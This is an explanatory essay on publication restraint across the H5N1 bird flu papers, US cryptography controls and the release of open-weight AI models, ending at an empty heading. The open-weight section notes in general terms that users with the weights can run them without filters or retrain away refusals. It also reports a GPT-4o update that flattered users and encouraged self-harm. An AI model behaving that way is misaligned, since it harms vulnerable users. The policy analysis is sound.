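# Publication restraint in biology and cryptography, and the spread of open-weight AI models

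## What are publication restraint and open-weight models?

Publication restraint is the practice of withholding, redacting, delaying or limiting access to a research result or tool because people might misuse it. Biologists and cryptographers had argued about it for years before AI researchers took up the question around 2019. AI developers are often deciding whether to release a working model rather than a paper. An open-weight model is one that its developer puts online for anyone to download. By 2026, some of these models had come close to the best in the world.

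Research is dual-use when people can use its results for both benefit and serious harm. Most of science fits that definition if it is read loosely, so the US government has used a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency, gives the 2012 definition on its page *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. It covers life sciences research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that someone could apply directly to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a broad scale. The 2012 policy and a companion from 2014 applied to only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. Several experts who gave evidence for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) thought this both too broad and too narrow, because some work on the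 listed pathogens raises no concern and some worrying experiments fall outside the list.

### The forms of restraint

A scientist with a worrying result has several options besides publishing it in full right away. Roughly from strictest to mildest, they are not doing the work, not publishing it, sharing it only with vetted people, publishing it with parts removed, and publishing it later. In 2007 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, grouped the options under content, timing and distribution. The board's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* also says that any restriction should be a rare exception.

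Current U.S. policy is to stop one class of experiment from being done at all. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term means work that makes a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, among other listed outcomes, where the consequences for society could be significantly negative. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the policy replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. The government enforces the policy through federal funding and only encourages institutions that receive none to follow it. The policy does not restrict most purely computational work, and the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation. The policy has little on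 publication beyond a suggestion that journal editors "could consider" tougher review.

Once the work exists, the researcher can decline to publish. That keeps the result from everyone, including people who would check it or use it to build a defence, and the protection lasts only until replication, when someone else independently reproduces the result. American policy favours publication. A presidential directive known as NSDD-189 rules out restrictions on unclassified, federally funded research except where a statute provides for them. Journals can still carry out prepublication review, in which they examine a paper for security risks before it appears. Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, told the National Academies that six papers from 2015 and 2016 had seemed to need such a review, and that the journal had rejected none of them because of risk.

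Sharing the result only with vetted people is difficult in practice. Campbell, who called the arrangement practically infeasible, asked the Academies who would hold the data, who would decide which applicants qualified, and how a university would keep a document confidential once its staff had it.

Redaction means publishing a finding without the details that would help someone misuse it. Campbell said *Nature* had decided in 2012 against redacting key findings, because reviewers can't properly assess a paper without its key data or methods, and other researchers can't build on it. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that software poses a further difficulty, because no level of detail in practical know-how gives a reader enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. For example, DialoGPT's makers at Microsoft worried that the chatbot would give offensive replies, so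 they released the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but those who found a substitute online had a working chatbot.

Delay is easier to defend because it is temporary. The NSABB wanted any deferral to have a clearly defined end point. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) applied the idea to machine learning, suggesting that a developer could wait until a fixed date, reassess every couple of months, or hold off until some outside event, such as another group's replication. The paper's options also include staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, by size, feature or audience, with time between steps to study its effects. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Delay provides lead time, the interval between a capability's first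 appearance in restricted form and the arrival of a freely downloadable equivalent. Lead time is useful only if somebody acts during it, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

All of these measures need a chokepoint, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a result from spreading. A funder can be one before the work starts. Journals are weaker chokepoints than they used to be because preprints, talks and blogs often make results public long before formal publication. Governments can try to create a chokepoint by law, for example through export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, two lawyers who presented to the Academies' committee, judged these controls a poor fit for research results. The controls do not cover exchanges between Americans inside the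 United States, and under the Commerce Department's rules a researcher can free otherwise unrestricted work from them by publishing it.

### Weights, and who gets them

Today's AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units with connections of varying strength between them. Each strength is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm shows the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first phase of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

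Copying the finished weights involves none of that expense. They are a file, and whoever has it can run and modify the model. A biology paper only describes an experiment on a virus, so a reader still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to repeat it. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, observed that the field nonetheless shares models as if they were scientific descriptions, which gives them a kind of "diplomatic immunity".

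Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt. They conclude that the danger from open-weight frontier models, those among the most capable at a given date, lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The safety organisation Concordia AI produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models.

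*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed through staged, hosted, cloud-based and downloadable to fully open. Hosted and cloud-based services are forms of structured access, which lets people use a model through a service its developer controls, without giving them the weights. Shevlane reasons that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that its owner can let others use within limits. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was an early example of structured access. Approved customers sent it requests over the internet under OpenAI's rules, while OpenAI kept the weights.

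Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but withhold the training code and training data. People often mistakenly call these models "open source". Full open source would include the code and data, under a licence that places few limits on users. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and with code for running the model but not for training it. Outsiders can study and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

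Keeping a model's weights private does not fully keep its abilities from spreading either. Developers can train another model on its outputs, a process called distillation, so that the new model acquires some of the same abilities. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

### What developers lose and users gain

A developer who releases a model's weights permanently gives up several powers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists them in its July 2026 post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*: detecting and disrupting misuse, improving safeguards as people find holes in them, controlling who has access, and withdrawing the model.

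In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot roll back gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

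Hosting sites can partly remedy a harmful release by taking the file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers, though not to a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere. In a 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute suggested that developers could also make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. But a corrected version helps only those who install it. When many products are built on a few open models, an unrepaired flaw remains in all of them.

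Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Companies add filters to closed models and watch for abuse, but a user who has the weights can run the model without the filters, and further training can undo its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Carefully worded requests get past the defences of closed models too, but their developers have a chance to notice and respond. Developers can also release a closed model's weights later, whereas they cannot recall weights once released.

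Users gain much of the control that the developer loses, and they can put it to good use. An organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own machines and send nothing to an outside company. A business or laboratory that depends on a particular model need not worry that the provider will change or retire it. Users can also adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, which the developer may never do.

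Open-weight models also tend to be cheap. The UK AI Security Institute compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are based on advertised prices, so an organisation running the open-weight models itself would pay a different amount.

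Some research on how models work internally, including research by the institute's own staff, requires direct access to the weights. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 let independent groups do safety research on a system near the frontier. Supporters of open release also argue that it spreads commercial and political power beyond a few firms and countries.

Whether the gains exceed the losses depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite that judgement without the condition, a large omission in a framework about frontier models. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It is sensible for a single decision, but a long series of releases that each add an acceptable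 amount of risk can still increase total risk substantially.

### When has a norm spread?

One developer's restraint has spread as a norm when other developers follow it even though it puts them at a disadvantage and no law requires it. The disadvantage is part of the definition because of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem, in which some groups agree to withhold work and a group that ignores the agreement gains a competitive edge.

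Much apparent restraint fails this test. A university that drops an experiment because federal rules forbid paying for it is obeying a funding condition. A company that keeps its weights secret to sell access is protecting its revenue. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) noted in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that AI researchers already often held back code, data and models for practical and commercial reasons. Motives can also be mixed, as in OpenAI's handling of GPT-3, which Shevlane attributes partly to commerce and partly to fear of mass-produced disinformation. Outsiders cannot tell whether either motive alone would have been enough. The clearest cases of restraint are therefore those in which developers stood to gain from release and held back anyway.

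In 2019, AI research had a strong norm of openness. Researchers expected one another to share code and models promptly, and many leading conferences were beginning to demand it. The norm held even though no statute required sharing and rivals benefited from the work. Restraint had to displace this established habit, and it has not become the default for model weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of practice in the European Union, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and international forums, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

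## What happened in the bird flu publication dispute of 2011–12?

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that seldom infects people, but by early 2012, 59% of those with confirmed infections had died. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds, and health officials feared it would one day evolve to pass easily from person to person. In 2006 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) convened a panel to set priorities for flu research, and the panel asked for experiments on how this might happen. The NIH then commissioned and paid for several. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that its members had considered laboratory safety carefully but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface". His remark appears in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a reprint of *Nature*'s account from May 2012.

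By September 2011 two teams had made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals that flu researchers commonly use to stand in for people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, sent his team's paper to *Nature*. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the NSABB at the time, writes in *H5N1* (2014) that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice.

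### The advice to redact

Scientists had wanted a board of this kind. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, many researchers feared that the government would start censoring their work, and their societies pushed for self-regulation with help from an advisory panel. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the NSABB, said that most of what it had done was "to push back against harsher regulations". His remark appeared in January 2012 in *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, another article that Scientific American reprinted from *Nature*. The board had reviewed only six papers since its founding. Two of them, in 2005, described the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the board had asked only that the authors spell out the public health benefits.

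Eight board members received the H5N1 manuscripts by courier on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after reading. The rest of the board soon joined the review, and over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they agreed unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The NIH announced the recommendation, the board's first to restrict a paper, on 20 December.

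The members defended the decision in a joint article in *Science*, reprinted with the other official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They cited the risk of a pandemic that might kill more people than the one of 1918, and how easily others could repeat the work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first disliked redaction as a slippery slope, but the data and the expert analysis persuaded him that the papers amounted to a recipe. Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, stressed that nobody could take the details back once they were out.

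The most persuasive part of the argument for redaction was that it would keep most of the value of the work while removing much of the danger. The warning that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals was valuable because scientists had not previously known whether it could, but governments could act on that warning without knowing how the two teams had made their viruses. The board also meant for researchers and health officials with a legitimate need to receive the full papers.

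Many flu researchers opposed redaction, as did the virologist Vincent Racaniello. Their best argument was that the details made the work useful. Health agencies collect flu viruses from birds and people, and with a list of worrying genetic changes they would know which samples to take seriously. Vaccine developers might use the same information. Redaction also might not stop a capable wrongdoer, because the two teams had used well-known methods. Experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 concluded that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the redacted details.

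Much therefore depended on whether anyone monitoring the virus could use the details soon. Some board members doubted this, pointing out that H5N1 might evolve in nature by a different route than it had in the laboratory, so watching for the published changes could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

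Other critics thought the board had done too little. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, called it "a way of pretending there is some kind of oversight" and wanted a mandatory system. Laura Kahn of Princeton argued that the time to act was when scientists applied for funding. The NSABB could not have done that on its own, because it could review a project only when the health department asked.

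### The research pause and the change in Fouchier's account

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They would do no experiments likely to make highly pathogenic H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and none with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they would observe the pause too. Meanwhile, the journals held back the papers. The researchers later extended the pause, and it lasted a year.

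No law required the pause, and the researchers who joined it gave up work in their own specialty, which makes it the clearest case of voluntary restraint in the dispute. But it applied to new experiments, and its organisers never offered it as a reason to withhold the two papers. They defended the safety and importance of their research in the statement announcing the pause.

During the pause, Fouchier began to describe his virus differently. Peter Sandman, who had worked with government agencies on communicating about influenza, documented Fouchier's statements in *Science versus Spin* (2012). At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Fouchier had reportedly said that the virus spread between ferrets as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told a *Science* reporter that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *New Scientist* and ABC News reported that it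 killed ferrets that caught it through the air, and Sandman found no sign that Fouchier had corrected either report.

On 29 February 2012, at a meeting of the American Society for Microbiology, Fouchier said that the virus appeared to spread poorly and that ferrets infected through the air did not become severely ill. He added that most people probably had some protection from earlier bouts of seasonal flu. When Racaniello asked him about the discrepancy in a podcast interview in March, Fouchier replied that many press quotations were wrong and that his original manuscript had been clear on the point. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the NSABB who had read the manuscript, disagreed. He said it had led the board to believe that airborne infection was lethal.

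Sandman concluded that Fouchier had stressed the danger when he wanted attention and played it down once it threatened publication. Sandman acknowledged that he was inferring a motive, and outsiders could not compare the original paper with the revised one. The inconsistency in the public statements is better documented. Sandman also criticized both camps for using evidence like lawyers. Some supporters of publication argued both that H5N1 was not especially dangerous and that the papers were essential to averting a catastrophe, which are hard to reconcile.

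The episode exposed a weakness in reviewing research so late. The board relied heavily on the authors, who wanted to publish, to explain what their viruses could do. Most of the board members who spoke to *Science* in early March said the new account had not reduced their concern, because the virus had still gained a new kind of host and a new way to spread.

### Why redaction failed

The board's advice was not binding. The journals could legally print the papers in full, and under American law the authors could post them online. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* took the board's concerns seriously, but they would not decide whether to redact the papers until the government explained how legitimate researchers would get the missing parts.

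The government had no way to do this, though the NIH had said in December that officials were working on one. Steinbruner and his colleagues had proposed a system for vetted readers in 2007, after studying a scenario much like this one. He said they had told the NSABB about it, to no effect. Keim replied that working out how to distribute sensitive information was "not our job".

The WHO brought 22 participants to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical answer. Under tight security, they read both the full and the redacted papers. They tried to work out who would qualify for the details, which organisation would decide, and how laboratories in many countries could receive the information and keep it secret. They concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly enough to meet the urgent public-health need for the data. They preferred full publication, after a review of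 safety and an effort to explain the research to the public. Many participants were flu researchers, so the group was hardly neutral, but its practical objections did not depend on its members' view of the risk.

Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told the NSABB in March that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws would prevent the government from setting up selective access quickly. American export rules exempt published research, but details that a journal leaves out may not qualify, and sending them to a scientist abroad could then require a licence. The government warned in a footnote to its March 2012 policy on dual-use research that restricting publication could have consequences under export law.

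Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's member states had agreed on a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, were likely to see redaction as the United States keeping useful information from them. If those countries stopped sharing samples, everyone would have a harder time watching for a pandemic.

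By the time the NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March, redaction was effectively no longer an option, so its members could recommend publishing each paper only in full or not at all. Their reversal therefore looks less like a change of mind than it might seem from the votes alone, because in November they had been comparing publication with a compromise that turned out not to be available.

The members spent two hours reading the revised manuscripts and reportedly questioned Fouchier for another two. They voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, which described a much less dangerous virus. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications. The majority judged that Fouchier's revised paper would not immediately enable misuse, that it could help surveillance, and that withholding it would damage international cooperation.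 The minority thought that it would enable misuse in the near term and that the benefits were further off.

Keim, who would not say how he had voted, reported that the 12 members in the majority were still unsure how dangerous Fouchier's virus was. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against, said he had not had enough time to assess new data that had not yet gone through peer review. Osterholm complained in a letter that the organisers had chosen one-sided speakers, but the board's director at the NIH disputed this.

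Critics also raised a conflict of interest. The NIH managed the board, had paid for the experiments and funded some members' research. Imperiale admitted that the thought of offending a funder had crossed his mind, but said he had voted for publication according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that paid for the work, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous".

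Collins and the health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 21 June. The dispute had delayed the papers by roughly seven and eight months, counted from the day they reached the board.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. The American debate had surprised Dutch officials, and many of them wanted to block the paper but had no law designed for this. They turned to European Union export controls, which cover information useful for making weapons but exempt basic scientific research. In March 2012 Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could stop publication by refusing an export licence, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, from the news service of CIDRAP,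 an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

Fouchier maintained that his research was basic and needed no licence. In April he told CIDRAP that he would never apply for one for a journal article, explaining, "We do not want to create a precedent here" (*Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest, and on 27 April Bleker informed parliament that he would grant the licence (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie*, 2012).

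Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway to challenge the principle that scientists need a licence to publish. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It held that officials should read the exemptions strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic research, as CIDRAP reported in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015 without deciding the question. The judges reasoned that Erasmus had already received its licence, so it had no grounds for complaint and the lower court should not have heard the case.

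The government believed that the courts had vindicated its approach, but the other side could take some comfort that the only judgment in the government's favour no longer stood. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, discussed the outcome in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He thought that most people in the field still assumed that they had to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should go to court before applying. He was less sure about a paper in a Dutch journal, which formally would not be an export, although readers abroad could see it within minutes. His slides for a meeting in Geneva, *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), listed the legal basis for licensing such publications as still unclear.

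Unlike the NSABB, the Dutch government claimed legal power over the paper, backed by penalties, and it used that power to allow publication.

### From reviewing proposals to banning experiments

American policy moved in the direction Kahn had wanted. The NSABB's 2007 proposals for oversight were still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*. On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the government released a policy on dual-use research that covered 15 agents and toxins. Federal agencies now had to look for such research among the projects they funded or planned to fund, assess the risks and agree on ways to reduce them. A companion policy in September 2014 required universities and other institutions to review such research too. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using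 Pathogens*, points out that the 2012 policy would have caught the H5N1 projects when the scientists first proposed them.

In February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause, the health department added a stricter review for experiments expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Each project had to meet seven conditions and be approved by officials above the funding agency. The most important condition, according to Gerald Epstein, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Without that condition, scientists trying to learn how to fight a threat might create one that would never have existed outside the laboratory.

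A series of accidents then shifted attention from terrorism to laboratory safety. In 2014 federal laboratories reported that they had mistakenly shipped live anthrax, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. None involved the kind of experiment that Fouchier and Kawaoka had done, but they made it harder to believe that the best laboratories never make mistakes. One group of scientists called for a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was safe and essential, and that its benefits were too unpredictable to calculate accurately.

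On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agencies could exempt work that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a framework based on White House guidance from that January. The framework covered any pathogen that scientists might make both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, instead of a short list of viruses.

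Over the next seven years, only four proposals went through the new review. The department approved two with changes, funded the less worrying parts of a third and rejected the fourth. People who had helped write the policy had expected many more. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If not, most of this research was escaping review. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

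The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject far more political. Senators and officials argued over whether NIH-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan counted as "gain-of-function", a term biologists use for almost any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property. In 2022 Congress told the White House to set a consistent policy for research on enhanced pathogens. The policy, published in May 2024, merged the earlier rules and widened their scope. It also dropped the requirement that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, a decision Epstein calls difficult to explain.

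The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. That month President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" and ordered a replacement policy. This became the funding ban of 20 July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described it as the first explicit prohibition. The 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules had allowed officials to approve risky work if the benefits justified it. The new policy removes that option for research that meets its definition.

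The U.S. government requires the researcher's institution to assess any work that might meet the definition, and then a single independent body serving all the funding agencies to review it. Scientists whose results unexpectedly meet the definition must stop and report within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and institutions 180 days, until January 2027, to form their committees. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's effective date.

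Some scientists who favour tight rules are unhappy with these. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too harshly. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Both comments appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. The report gives their worries some support, noting that about half of 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Those projects were to remain suspended under the new policy.

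### What became of withholding papers

The dispute led to a lasting US system for reviewing experiments before they begin, but not to a comparable practice of withholding results. The 2012 policy included voluntary redaction only as a last resort if milder measures failed, along with classifying the research or ending its funding. Under the health department's 2013 conditions, officials could fund an H5N1 experiment only if they expected scientists to share its findings broadly. The 2017 guidance softened this to communicating results "responsibly", which left room to withhold some of them.

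When the NSABB voted to publish the two papers, it also urged the government to build a secure system for sharing sensitive findings with selected scientists and health officials, because it expected more such cases soon. Keim and several other members said afterwards that controlled access would still have been the best course for the H5N1 papers. The 2026 policy does not create such a system, but it directs researchers to consider the risks of the information they produce, and their plans to reduce those risks can include warning a journal before they submit a paper.

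Ehrlich proposed in 2014 that the president replace the board with an independent commission, which would advise agencies on funding and help journal editors with difficult manuscripts. The review body in the 2026 policy has a role similar to the first of these, examining proposals for federal funding. Editors therefore still have to decide for themselves what to do with a finished paper.

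## What happened when the United States tried to restrict cryptography?

Cryptography is the study of codes that keep messages secret. Until the 1970s, most American expertise in it belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States. When academics and companies took up the subject, the government tried to contain it. From 1977 to the early 1980s, the dispute was over research papers and ended in a voluntary review that few researchers minded. In the 1990s, the dispute was over software, which the government tried to control through arms export law.

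### The 1977 letter

People who wanted to exchange secret messages had always needed to share a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the outline of another method, public-key cryptography, in which each person has a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT turned the idea into a working system, RSA. Its security depends on the fact that multiplying large primes is much easier than factoring their product. As Landau explained in the early 1980s in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, a computer could quickly find two 50-digit primes and multiply them, but nobody had a practical way to recover the primes from the 100-digit product.

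In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University on the new work. Meyer warned that publishing such research might break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American rules on exporting weapons, because foreigners would see it. The letter gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency denied any involvement, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on personal initiative.

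The MIT group stopped sending out its paper until the link to the NSA became public. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman in court, but said the university could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, Hellman presented his graduate students' papers while they stood beside him on the stage, because a prosecution would have been harder on them than on him. The government took no action, and the Justice Department advised that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their ideas about cryptography.

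Patent law gave officials stronger powers. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Seattle inventors of a cheap voice scrambler received a similar order. Most people who get such orders work on secret government projects or for large corporations and have little reason to object. But these inventors protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within the year. Davida's department had already published his design in a technical report, so the order could keep little of it secret.

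### Inman's appeal and the review of papers

Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA on the day Meyer wrote the letter. He visited researchers in California to find out why they cared about a product that, as far as he knew, only governments and drug dealers bought. They told him that businesses would soon need it to protect their computers. Inman still worried that foreign governments would adopt codes the NSA could not break. He first explored a law to restrict the research, but an internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". In 1979 he warned publicly that open publication was harming national security, and said the agency would seek legislation if academics and industry would not compromise.

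The NSA also tried to fund some of the research itself. In 1980 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, told Adleman that it could not support part of his work, and Inman telephoned to offer NSA money instead. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify his results. The NSF eventually gave him the grant, provided that he showed it any results that might need classifying and waited up to 60 days for a decision. Screening proposals had already failed once, with the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the same internal history, the NSA approved that grant because the application was too general for its reviewers to spot the threat. The purpose of the bird flu experiments, by contrast, was much clearer in advance.

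The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Eight of its nine members came from academia, most of them mathematicians or computer scientists, and the ninth was the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members, none of whom had security clearance for the task, did not feel able to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

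In January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the agency's advice. Davida, who was a member of the group, voted against the plan. He feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and thought the NSA should protect its secrets by staying ahead of everyone else.

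*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that researchers had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA by late 1982. The agency thought two of them had implications for national security, and its staff and the authors settled both cases amicably. An article by Landau gives a lower count of 35 papers but also says that the agency suggested minor changes to two. In later years the NSA asked some authors not to publish. It apparently once helped publish research that the Army had tried to suppress, according to *Privacy on the Line* (2007), a history of these disputes by Landau and Diffie, who took part in them.

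The review lasted about a decade, and most cryptographers came to accept it. It shows that scientists will cooperate with a security agency that replies quickly and seldom objects. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would give up something important, because taking part required almost no sacrifice. The journal considered the paper while the agency read it, and the author could ignore the agency's reply. The figures also leave out any researchers who had worrying results and did not submit them. The biggest discoveries, public-key cryptography and RSA, were in print before the review began.

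The field was also unusually easy to review. Wallerstein pointed out that it consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. One agency, the NSA, had both the expertise to assess those papers and a direct interest in doing so. The NSA worried that as the field grew, a major breakthrough would be more likely to get past review. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the arrangement eventually broke down because cryptography had acquired so many uses.

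Hellman was later unhappy with his own part in the dispute. He recalled that at its height he had stopped asking what was right and thought instead about the impact he could have. He now thinks he should have tried harder to understand both sides, although his predictions about the need for commercial encryption proved correct.

### PGP and the arms rules

Encryption software posed a different problem for the government because people could use it without understanding how it worked. The State Department treated encryption products as munitions, so exporting them required a licence. At the start of the 1990s Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. With his permission, someone posted it on the internet, where foreigners could copy it. Under the State Department's interpretation of the law, that was an illegal export.

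The investigation seems to have begun when RSA Data Security, the company that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had formed, complained of stolen intellectual property. PGP used the patented RSA method without permission and closely resembled a program the company sold. Zimmermann believed that customs officers hearing the complaint imagined disks smuggled out of a warehouse. A federal prosecutor in San Jose took up the case, and a grand jury heard evidence for more than a year. Meanwhile, programmers in other countries, where the patent did not apply, were developing PGP further.

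While the government was investigating Zimmermann, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, as a 600-page book. The press printed it in a typeface that scanners could read easily and sold it through its usual outlets worldwide. Diffie and Landau argue that the government would have looked foolish prosecuting Zimmermann while ignoring a famous university's press. The Justice Department dropped the case without explanation in 1996, so no court ruled on whether posting a program online counted as exporting it.

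### How the key-length limits worked

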